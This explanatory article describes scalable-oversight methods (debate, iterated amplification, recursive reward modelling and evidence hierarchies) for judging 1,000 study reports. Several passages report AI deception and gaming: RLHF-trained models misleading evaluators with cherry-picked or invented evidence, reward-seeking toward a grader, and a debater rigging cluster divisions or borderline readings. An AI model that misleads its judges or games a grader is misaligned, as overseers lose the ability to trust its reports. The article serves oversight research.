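# Hierarchical debate and recursive oversight for weighing large bodies of evidence

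## The problem of judging more evidence than anyone can read

Hierarchical debate and recursive oversight are ways to draw a conclusion from more evidence than any one person can read. They divide the evidence, or the question, into pieces small enough to judge. AI systems debate or assess each piece, and the results pass up through further rounds until a single conclusion remains. Both ideas come from research on scalable oversight, which studies methods that let a weaker judge supervise work too large or too difficult to check directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the common principle as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable.

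A health official may have 1,000 study reports to weigh in deciding whether a treatment works. The reports differ in size and quality, and they do not agree. The official, who is the judge in this example, has time to read perhaps ten. An AI system can read all 1,000 and write a two-page synthesis, but the judge must then decide whether the synthesis is right. Spot checks are of limited help. If the synthesis misreports 20 of the studies, a judge who checks it against ten randomly chosen reports will miss all 20 errors about four times in five. A spot check also will not catch a synthesis that describes every study accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from the studies as a whole.

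### Rewarding what looks right

Developers could try to train the AI to write better syntheses with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to score highly with the second. For the 1,000 reports, though, the ratings would reflect how a synthesis looks to someone who has read one percent of the evidence. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that although user satisfaction may be a fair proxy for benefit to society, a system that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the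 remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The model gave an argument along with its answer. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but when the reward model was built from general user preferences, evaluators accepted wrong answers 70.2 percent of the time after training, up from 46.7 percent before. The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

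Those figures need a large discount. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. In 86 to 88 percent of examples, the model in training also saw a shortened passage that did not contain enough to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. When they tried the newer model with the text still missing, it did not learn to fool the reward model, but it learned very little else, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. The judge of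 the 1,000 reports is in much the same position as that reward model. Even if training on such a judge's ratings produces no deception, it may teach the AI very little about the treatment.

An AI that performs well on ten reports, where the judge can read everything, could still behave differently on 1,000. An AI that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Apollo Research fine-tuned models on synthetic documents in which the grader preferred one behaviour and users or developers another (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, later versions chose the behaviour the grader preferred more often than earlier ones did on several tasks.

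### Three proposals from 2018

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three responses to this problem in 2018. Each describes how to train an AI system whose work a human cannot evaluate directly, and each gives the human something smaller to judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns evaluation into a contest between two AI agents. Both receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the agent that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

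Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge considers one new point at a time, and the exchange ends when an agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. A full case for either destination would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through that tree, and if both agents are strong and choose their best arguments, the outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say should be tested by experiment.

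Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require, suggests which questions such a game could settle. If a fast, error-free procedure *H* replaces the human and checks statements about a question *q*, a single agent can establish anything of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some statement x passes the check. Adding an opponent extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement x survives every possible reply y. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes questions whose full argument tree is exponentially large. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because real judges make errors and real agents do not play perfectly.

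The judge need not see all the source material either. Debaters can reveal small parts of it, provided they cannot falsify what they reveal. If one debater claims that the treatment works, the other might show the judge one report's table of patients who dropped out. Evidence synthesis is still hard for debate to handle, because many judgements combine several lines of evidence while a debate explores one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as by addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general. For an argument built from many weak findings, they would have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the stated confidence was too high.

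Debate is still unfinished as a safety method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on it. UK AISI's summary of the sketch lists what is still missing, including human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough and a form of debate in which no one can win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

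In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into subquestions. Copies of the current AI model answer these, and the person combines the results into a full answer. The model then learns to produce that answer by itself. Once it has improved a little, the person and several copies of the new model can handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. A comparison of two transit systems might begin with separate subquestions about cost, usefulness and risk, each of which splits again. The person never has to read all of a large document, because the subquestions can concern smaller and smaller parts of it, down to isolated facts. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone, if only slightly. The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding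 the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split the questions, so they did not test this assumption on people.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a human evaluates an agent's work with help from other agents. The first agent learns a narrow task from ordinary human feedback. It then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which helps the user evaluate the next one. When the task is to write a novel, assistants might summarise the plot and check the grammar. For the 1,000 reports, one assistant could check whether each trial assigned patients to treatment at random, and another could check whether the synthesis had left out any trials.

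The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when the output is only a yes or a no, which bears directly on the treatment question. It holds again if the user also requires an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They add that the split must cover every aspect of the outcome, since the next agent may push any unevaluated aspect in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

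The proposals differ most in who splits up the question. Amplification requires a person who can think of useful subquestions, at least until the AI can take over that job, and recursive reward modelling requires a complete list of things to evaluate. In debate, the opponent chooses which claim to attack, so the method could work even where no human would have found the right subquestion. Bowkis and colleagues object that all three assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and that the answers are easy to put back together. Experts may disagree even on a small question, such as how much a trial should count if a third of its patients dropped out. Splitting helps as long as the small questions are easier than the large one. Combining the answers is harder when the findings share a source of error, such as a faulty method of measurement.

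### Two literatures with one name

Searches for work on AI debate also turn up a large literature on a different method, usually called "multi-agent debate". An early example is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a language model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the other answers and revises its own, and the process repeats until, in most cases, the copies agree. The method is meant to produce a better answer, and it involves no human judge and no reward for winning. With three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems reached 81.8 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for a single copy and 69.0 percent for a majority vote.

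*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some approaches require consensus, others do not, and some let a judge make the final decision. The survey excludes debates with human participants and arrangements in which agents carry out separate subtasks and merely pass the results along. Much of the communication in an evidence hierarchy is of this second kind.

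The difference affects what a judge can conclude from the outcome. Du and colleagues could measure their gains because the problems had known answers. They also noticed that the models were rather agreeable, and that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers. For a judge without an answer key, agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the answer is right, since all of them may have made the same mistake. Adversarial debate should help that judge more by producing a specific point of disagreement to examine. Hierarchical debate uses "debate" in this adversarial sense, meaning a contest in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge and are rewarded for winning.

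### The evidence hierarchy

An evidence hierarchy is a tree with single pieces of evidence, called leaves, at the bottom and the overall conclusion at the top. In the treatment example, each of the 1,000 reports is a leaf, but a leaf can also be a single claim simple enough to judge directly. Ten reports form a cluster, a small group of items judged together in one round. A node is the point where a cluster is reduced to one result, whether by a debate, a single model's assessment or a human reading. The result, called the node verdict, may be a yes or no, a probability or a written summary.

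The 1,000 reports form 100 clusters, which yield 100 verdicts. Those verdicts form ten new clusters, which yield ten verdicts that go to one final node.

| Level | Items going in | Nodes (clusters of ten) | Verdicts coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 reports | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 verdicts | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 verdicts | 1 | 1, the overall conclusion |

The tree has 111 nodes. Its depth, the number of levels of nodes between the leaves and the conclusion, is three. With *n* leaves in equal clusters of size *b*, the depth is log_b(n), rounded up if necessary; here log₁₀(1,000) = 3. A long debate at one node does not change the tree's depth.

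Every node also needs an aggregation rule, which determines its verdict from the results below it. Suppose seven small trials in one cluster favour the treatment and three large ones find no effect. A majority vote produces a yes, but weighting each trial by its number of patients may well produce a no. A language model that reads the ten reports and writes a summary is also applying a rule, although no one has written it down.

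The 2018 proposals are training methods, and the argument that debate favours honesty is about agents trained to play almost optimally. An evidence hierarchy can also use models that have already been trained and are only told to argue or assess. Such a system has the same structure as the proposals, but the argument about honesty does not automatically apply to it.

The judge with time for ten documents can now read either the ten verdicts just below the top, which cover all the evidence but are two steps removed from it, or the ten reports in one cluster, which are one percent of the evidence. Whether either is enough depends on how verdicts form on the way up the tree and how someone can check them on the way down. It also depends on how much more computation and human time the tree needs when 1,000 reports become 100,000, and on whether a mistake about a single report disappears at the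 next node, spreads to other verdicts, or reaches the top intact.

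## Building a conclusion upward, checking it downward, and what each costs

An evidence hierarchy can work in two directions. An upward pass starts with the reports and produces a conclusion, while a downward check starts with a conclusion an AI has already stated and leads to one piece of evidence the judge can read.

### The upward pass

With 1,000 reports in clusters of ten, the upward pass has four steps:

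1. Divide the reports into 100 clusters.
2. Hold a round on every cluster. In a debate, one AI argues that the ten reports support the treatment, another argues that they do not, and a judge decides. In a plain assessment, a single model reads the ten reports and gives a result.
3. Record every node verdict in the same form, for instance a probability that the treatment works and two sentences of reasons.
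4. Treat the verdicts as new evidence and repeat the first three steps until a single verdict, the overall conclusion, is left.

An AI has to judge most of these rounds, because a human who judged the 100 bottom rounds would have to follow arguments about all 1,000 reports, and the hierarchy would save no time. Irving and colleagues faced the same shortage of human time in training debaters, and proposed that a model trained on people's decisions judge most of the debates. This is feasible if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

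The designer also has to decide what debaters above the bottom level may see. If they see only ten verdicts, they cannot correct an error in any of them. Letting them quote the reports underneath allows them to reopen the earlier question, but a second-level round may then involve 100 reports.

### The downward check

Suppose an AI, the proposer, claims that the treatment works and lists the ten verdicts that claim rests on. An opponent disputes one of them. The proposer defends it by listing the ten verdicts it came from, and the opponent disputes one of those. The proposer then lists the ten reports behind that verdict and what each one found. The opponent picks a report, the judge reads it, and the proposer loses if the report does not show what the proposer claimed. The proposer also loses if, at any level, the ten listed results do not justify the verdict above them.

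Irving and colleagues illustrate downward checking with a counting problem. A debater states how many prime numbers lie in a huge range and how many lie in its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and the dispute continues until one number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that one number is prime.

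Questions about averages and totals require this kind of descent. Irving and colleagues note that even finding the mean of a large data set takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of its size. The judge must also understand how the debaters have divided the data. Other questions need no descent. To show that at least one of the 1,000 reports describes a death caused by the treatment, a debater can produce that report.

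Software engineers already settle disputes this way. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a protocol in which two parties who disagree about the result of a long computation narrow the dispute to the first step on which they differ, and judges check that step. If each round divides the remaining steps into *c* parts, a computation of *t* steps takes log *t* / log *c* rounds. For example, a million steps take six rounds when each round divides them into ten parts.

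Evidence is harder to check this way. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that the known protocols of this type are designed for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. A language model may read the same ten reports differently on two occasions, and the judge cannot read all 1,000. Irving and colleagues describe a related weakness in simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible even though the end result would almost never occur. A proposer could similarly settle every borderline report in favour of the treatment, which could reverse the conclusion even though no single reading would be bad enough to lose a dispute.

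### Using both

The two procedures work together if the system stores every verdict from the upward pass. The proposer then has to defend a record made before the dispute began, so it cannot invent a convenient breakdown of the evidence after the opponent chooses a target. The opponent may search the whole record for the weakest point. If a dispute shows that the system misread a report, only the three nodes above that report need new rounds, and the system keeps the other 108 verdicts.

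Irving and colleagues similarly connect debate to amplification, in which a person combines answers to subquestions. In theory, amplification with recursion of polynomial depth can solve the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE. They suggest bringing amplification closer to debate by training the part that asks subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. In an evidence hierarchy, the opponent would do this by searching the stored verdicts for inconsistencies.

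### Rounds, levels and reading time

Each round takes in *k* items and returns one, so it removes k − 1 items. Reducing *N* reports to one conclusion removes N − 1 items, so it takes about (N − 1)/(k − 1) rounds, or 999/9 = 111 in the treatment example. The depth is log_k(N), as before, and a disputed path passes through one node per level.

| Reports | Cluster size | Rounds in the upward pass | Levels |
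|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 111 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 11,111 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 111,111 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,101 | 3 |

More of the work happens at the bottom level than the number of rounds suggests. Suppose a report runs to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a verdict to 300. The bottom level then reads 10 million tokens, the second 30,000 and the third 3,000, so adding levels adds very little reading compared with reading the reports once. Debate at the bottom requires much more, because two debaters and a judge who all read the reports in full process 30 million tokens before any replies.

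Rounds on the same level don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. If a round takes five minutes, the 111 rounds take over nine hours in sequence and 15 minutes in parallel. A million reports would take half an hour, with enough computing capacity to run 100,000 rounds at once. The steps of a single descent must run in sequence, because each choice depends on the answer before it, but several descents can run in parallel.

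A human who follows one descent through the treatment tree reads two lists of ten verdicts, one list of ten claims about reports, and one report. With a million reports, the human reads five lists of verdicts, but still only one list of claims and one report. Debate can reduce the reading further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. One debater writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and the other points to a single step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* logic gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. In the treatment tree, the opponent would name one of the 111 nodes and the judge would read only that cluster. However, the proof assumes that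 the debaters have unlimited ability and that each step is plainly right or wrong, and whether a verdict follows from ten conflicting trials is often a matter of opinion.

These figures also assume an opponent who knows where the mistake is. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a rule for an opponent who doesn't know. The opponent picks items at random, with probabilities calculated from the aggregation rule and the proposer's claims. If the overall conclusion is false, one descent through *d* levels exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number ρ is larger when fewer wrong results can overturn a verdict. In their example of a majority vote in which two thirds of the papers supposedly support a claim, ρ is 4.

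With that value at every node, a descent through three levels succeeds one time in 64 in the worst case. A judge with time for ten descents would then have about a 15 percent chance of catching a false conclusion, and would need about 190 descents to reach 95 percent. With two levels, ten descents would give about a 48 percent chance in the same worst case. When the opponent is blind, larger clusters and fewer levels are therefore much better, provided that the AI judges can handle the larger clusters.

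Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had earlier set out to limit the work an honest debater must do, since the 2018 version of debate could require exponentially many steps. Their protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, needs only one human judgement, but its running time grows with the size of the entire tree, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. That objection applies to trees of arguments that branch without natural limit. An evidence hierarchy over 1,000 reports has 1,000 leaves, and an AI can read them all.

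### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026; first released in December 2025) provides the best evidence that something like the upward pass works on millions of tokens. A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary language model run inside a program, so it doesn't have to read its whole input at once. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the input's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and split it up. That code can call a language model on any part, for instance by looping over 1,000 documents with one call for each, and save the answers. The main model receives only a shortened printout of the results, then writes more code until it has an answer.

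Zhang and colleagues tested this on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, with 1,000 documents per question. Each set of documents totalled 6 to 11 million tokens, while GPT-5, the main model, could take in 272,000. The RLM answered 91.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.5 percent for an agent that read the documents in order and summarised whenever its context filled up. The RLM cost an average of $0.99 per question, and the agent cost $0.57.

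This result is weaker evidence against summarising than it seems. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to write the summaries, whereas the RLM called the stronger GPT-5-mini. Each answer also depended on only a few of the 1,000 documents, so a large part of the task was finding them. An RLM that could write code but could not call other models still reached 88.0 percent. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran on a different model, reached 84.0 percent with the documents kept outside its context.

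The treatment question is more like OOLONG, a benchmark where the answer depends on nearly every entry in the input. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on it when it read everything directly, 46.0 with summaries and 56.5 as an RLM. Without calls to other models, the RLM scored 36.0. On a harder version, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.0. Splitting up the reading therefore seems to help most when all the evidence counts. But the main OOLONG test used inputs of 131,000 tokens, about the length of 13 of the 1,000 reports.

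Adding more levels of calls did not reliably help. GPT-5 did best on the pairs task with more than one level, but Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues blame coding errors, which spread when every called model also writes code. The system was also slow because the calls ran one after another, and a few runs that went badly cost far more than the rest.

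Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG questions when it read the text directly, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0, 42.1 and 33.7, but its apparent gain from recursion may not be real, because in at least one run the zero came from answers in the wrong format. On a simple search task, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 with two levels. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so the results show that recursion can hurt, but not by how much. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), a controlled test of hierarchical retrieval, likewise found no steady improvement with depth, and no differences between depths remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

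An RLM differs from an evidence hierarchy in two ways that matter to the judge. The model decides how to divide the input as it goes, so two runs may produce different trees. It also has no opponent with a reason to point out when it misreads a cluster.

### What recursion can do in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, ICML 2026) proves that letting a model call itself can greatly reduce the context length it needs. The model can pause, hand a subtask to a fresh copy with its own context, and receive only the answer. The paper distinguishes the length of the longest single context from the total length of all contexts in progress. If each context can hold *S* tokens, and *S* is at least the length of the input, a model with unlimited recursion can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps of computation. A model working in a single context would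 need an exponentially longer one to do the same.

The result offers only limited support for evidence hierarchies because it requires very deep recursion, possibly exponentially deep. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve only what a single model could solve by summarising as it goes. This applies to a three-level tree, so its advantages over one long series of summaries must be practical, such as parallel rounds and verdicts that an opponent can dispute. Recursion saves working memory, but Yang and colleagues state that it does not shorten the input a call must read, so the system still has to read all 1,000 reports.

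Experiments by Yang and colleagues favour recursion. They trained small models of equal size to decide who wins positions in Go on a four-by-four board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the entire correct search 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for a model that wrote everything in one sequence and 5.6 percent for one that erased and summarised its earlier reasoning. On ordinary positions, however, all three identified the right winner at least 96 percent of the time. When the researchers counted only answers with a valid proof, the single-sequence model dropped from 96.9 to 81.6 percent. A yes or no can therefore be right for bad reasons, and the level above can't detect this if a node passes up only its verdict.

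### Are longer contexts enough?

A simpler solution would be to give a model all the evidence at once. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a context of one million tokens as standard among leading proprietary models, which would hold about 100 of the 1,000 reports. If contexts keep growing, all 1,000 reports may eventually fit.

A model may be unable to weigh the evidence even when all of it fits in the context. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on three tasks at several lengths. The model found a fact at a fixed position every time, up to 28,000 tokens. Its accuracy at finding the most common words fell to 90 percent at that length, and its accuracy at following a value through six steps was already down to about 30 percent at 16,000. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), longer contexts hurt the ability to combine information across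 documents more than any other skill. Qwen3-Coder's accuracy at combining information fell from 93.07 percent at 32,000 tokens to 60.70 percent at 200,000.

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared reading records directly with first condensing them into a compact running aggregate. Two models that read everything directly scored 28.7 and 43.1 percent on 174 tasks, but 80 of those tasks exceeded the 150,000-token limit and counted as failures. On the other 94, the models scored about 53 and 80 percent. With the aggregate, they scored 86.2 and 98.8 percent on the 80 tasks that had been too long.

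Wang's result for Kimi K2 suggests the opposite, at least for texts of up to 65,000 tokens, and most of these tests used small models or models from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 can probably weigh more evidence at once, which is a reason to use larger clusters. With 100 reports in each cluster, the treatment tree has 11 rounds and two levels, which also makes a false conclusion easier to catch when checking downward.

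*HMARS* (2026) found that methods which compress a text as they read can lose a passage whose importance becomes clear only later. But it also found that showing a frontier model the full document did not reliably give the best result.

Even a model that weighed all 1,000 reports perfectly would produce a single synthesis that the judge still had no practical way to check. A hierarchy's stored verdicts give an opponent specific claims to attack, which matters more for oversight than how much text the model can read.

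### Experiments on whole hierarchies

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used adversarial debate at every level of a hierarchy over a large body of evidence. The nearest is *ART* (2026), in which a supporter and an attacker compete in a tournament over a tree of reasoning and a judge decides between them, but each tree concerns a single claim. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses debate only in the second of its two stages. Models first assess a set of articles, and then one agent argues from the supporting articles and another from the refuting ones until a judge is convinced.

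Other experiments test separate parts of the method. Some stack several overseers above a single output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in fields where answers can be verified, and calls this a "narrower prerequisite" for the theoretical protocols. Support for the downward check comes mainly from proofs, and from computations far more orderly than a medical literature. The RLM results cover the upward pass, but without an opponent. Nobody seems to have measured whether a judge with time to read ten documents does better with a hierarchy and an opponent than with one long synthesis and ten randomly chosen reports.

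## How the evidence is divided into clusters

Before the first round, someone has to decide which ten reports go into each cluster. Debaters compare reports directly only within a cluster, and only the verdicts are compared across clusters. A contradiction between two reports, or a group of patients that appears in both, is therefore much easier to notice if the two reports are in the same cluster.

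### Ways to divide

| What a cluster has in common | What the first round can notice | What later rounds must sort out |
|---|---|---|
| One document | Details buried in an appendix | Every comparison between documents |
| Similar content | Near-duplicates and small differences between similar trials | Conflicts between unlike groups |
| One sub-question, such as side effects | Gaps and disagreements on that sub-question | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms |
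| One claim, such as "it lowers blood pressure" | Evidence for and against the claim | Whether the claims together support the treatment |
| One method or data source | A flaw that all the reports share | Whether other methods agree |
| Nothing, because chance decided | How mixed the evidence is | Duplicates and shared flaws |

Dividing by document adds a level at the bottom of the tree, because each report becomes a cluster of its own passages. Dividing by claim is useful only if reports on both sides go into the same cluster. If reports for the treatment and reports against it go into separate clusters, everyone knows the bottom verdicts in advance, and the real dispute starts at a higher level, where debaters may no longer see the reports.

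Random division is poor at catching duplicates. If two of the 1,000 reports describe the same patients, the chance that they land in the same cluster of ten is 9 in 999, or less than one percent. However, random division prevents anyone from arranging the clusters to suit a conclusion. Suppose every node takes a majority vote. Six yeses out of ten are enough at each of the three levels, so someone who controls the division can produce a yes at the top with only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 favourable reports, even if the other 784 are unfavourable. If the same 216 reports were scattered at random, they would form a majority in only about one of the 100 clusters. An AI that argues for a conclusion should therefore have no say in how the reports are divided.

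### Grouping by content

Much of the later work on automatic grouping derives from two systems from 2024. Both are forms of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. An ordinary search returns only a handful of passages, which helps little when the answer depends on the whole collection.

Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, build a tree of summaries over the text:

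1. Cut the text into chunks of about 100 tokens without breaking any sentence.
2. Convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Group chunks whose embeddings lie close together. The method estimates the probability that a chunk belongs to each group, so one chunk can join several.
4. Have a language model summarise each group.
5. Treat the summaries as new chunks and repeat from step 2 until no further grouping is possible.

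The software also chooses the number of groups, by minimising *k* ln(*N*) − 2 ln(*L*). Here *N* is the number of chunks, *k* is the number of parameters in the grouping model, and *L* measures how well the groups fit the data. More groups always fit better, but each one adds parameters, so an extra group is kept only if the better fit outweighs the increase in *k* ln(*N*). The method ignores the order of the text, so it can group passages that are hundreds of pages apart.

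With GPT-4, RAPTOR answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. The previous best was 62.3 percent, but that system used a much weaker language model. When Sarthi and colleagues kept the model and the search method fixed, adding the tree raised accuracy only from 54.9 to 56.6 percent. RAPTOR searches all levels of the tree at once and gives the model the best matches, which may be summaries or original passages, rather than reducing the text to one verdict.

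Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, introduced GraphRAG, which groups evidence by the people, places and things it mentions:

1. Cut the documents into chunks, and have a language model list the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them.
2. Combine the lists into a graph. Each entity is a point and each relationship is a line, with more weight the more often it appears.
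3. Divide the graph into communities, which are sets of entities with many links among themselves, and divide those again until they no longer split.
4. Summarise each community, using the summaries of smaller communities where the details don't fit.
5. When a question arrives, shuffle the summaries and deal them into batches. A model answers the question from each batch and scores its answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness.
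6. Discard answers that score zero, collect the rest in order of helpfulness until the context is full, and write the final answer from those.

For the treatment reports, the entities might be hospitals, laboratories and drug batches. Two reports with little else in common could share a community because both used the same laboratory, a link that grouping reports by similar wording might miss. Step 6 is riskier for weighing evidence, because if the model rates a batch of text as unhelpful, its contents can drop out before anyone has argued over them.

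Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, using at least a million tokens of text and 125 questions for each collection. A language model judged the GraphRAG answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary search in roughly three quarters of comparisons. Edge and colleagues also shuffled the original text, split it into batches and ran the same answering steps without a graph, which is a more informative comparison for judging the effect of grouping. The graph-based answers won only slightly more often, in 57 percent of comparisons on the podcasts and 64 percent on the news at the community levels they highlight. The number of distinct factual claims in the answers did not differ significantly between these two methods.

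Careful grouping thus made the answers only slightly more complete. But once the graph existed, answering from the top-level summaries took over 97 percent fewer tokens per question than going through the shuffled text. The experiments did not measure whether the answers were correct, which someone judging a treatment would most want to know.

### Grouping by document or by question

Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, give every document its own agent. A coordinating model first turns the question into a list of facts to extract, without seeing any document. Each agent then searches only its own document and reports each fact as found or not found. To merge the reports, the system:

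1. embeds them and measures how similar each pair is;
2. joins the most similar reports, then the most similar groups, until they form a single tree;
3. follows that tree upward, filling batches of up to 750,000 tokens with similar reports;
4. has a model condense each batch, and repeats the process until one text remains.

Akay and colleagues tested SPD-RAG on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers. Each question came with about 11 documents, all relevant, totaling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. SPD-RAG scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for ordinary RAG and 68.0 for a model that read everything at once, and it cost 38 percent as much as reading everything. It nearly matched the full reading on questions that compare figures across documents (42.2 against 42.7) but fell well behind on questions that need a chain of reasoning across documents (44.1 against 60.9). Only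 11 questions were of the second kind, and the document agents ran on a cheaper model, so separating the documents may not explain the whole gap.

These tests did not use the hierarchy because the agents' reports always fit into one batch, and Akay and colleagues say that the repeated merging remains unvalidated. Even the 1,000 treatment reports might not trigger it, since 1,000 findings of 300 tokens each total only 300,000 tokens. The list of facts is a more immediate concern, because if the coordinator omits the number of patients who dropped out, all 1,000 agents will omit it too.

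*DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question instead. A model drafts a table of contents for the document and decides whether the question draws on several sections. If not, an ordinary search is enough. If so, the model splits the question into sub-questions, and the system uses each sub-question's embedding as the starting centre of a cluster. The system groups passages around these centres, and a model summarises each cluster. The system then builds higher levels much as RAPTOR does.

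Trees built this way averaged 5 summary nodes, compared with 64 for RAPTOR, and took 41 seconds to build instead of 214, not counting preparation. When both used GPT-4o-mini, DTCRS answered 74.7 percent of the QuALITY questions correctly and RAPTOR 67.6 percent. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, DTCRS scored 58.5 with GPT-4 and RAPTOR 55.7. That comparison is less even, because Luo and colleagues took RAPTOR's score from the original experiments, which retrieved up to 2,000 tokens per question, while DTCRS retrieved up to 3,500. On NarrativeQA, which consists mostly of simple questions about long stories, DTCRS had no overall advantage.

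Deciding when to build a tree mattered as much as building it well. When Luo and colleagues removed the step that sorts questions by type, the score on QASPER with GPT-4o-mini fell from 44.5 to 37.2. Grouping the treatment reports by sub-question has the same weakness as amplification, because someone must think of the right sub-questions. If nobody asks about a rare side effect, it will have no cluster of its own, and reports of it may be scattered among other clusters.

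### Findings that depend on other clusters

Cross-cluster dependence occurs when a finding can be fully understood only alongside evidence in another cluster. Suppose one report shows that a certain blood-test kit reads too high. This finding alone is not evidence about the treatment, so it may be ignored within its cluster. But if thirty reports in other clusters used results from that kit, the finding could change how much weight they deserve. Akay and colleagues describe how an earlier system, LLM×MapReduce, distinguishes this kind of dependency from conflict, where two pieces of text contradict each other. Conflict is easier to detect at a higher node because contradictory verdicts at least look different.

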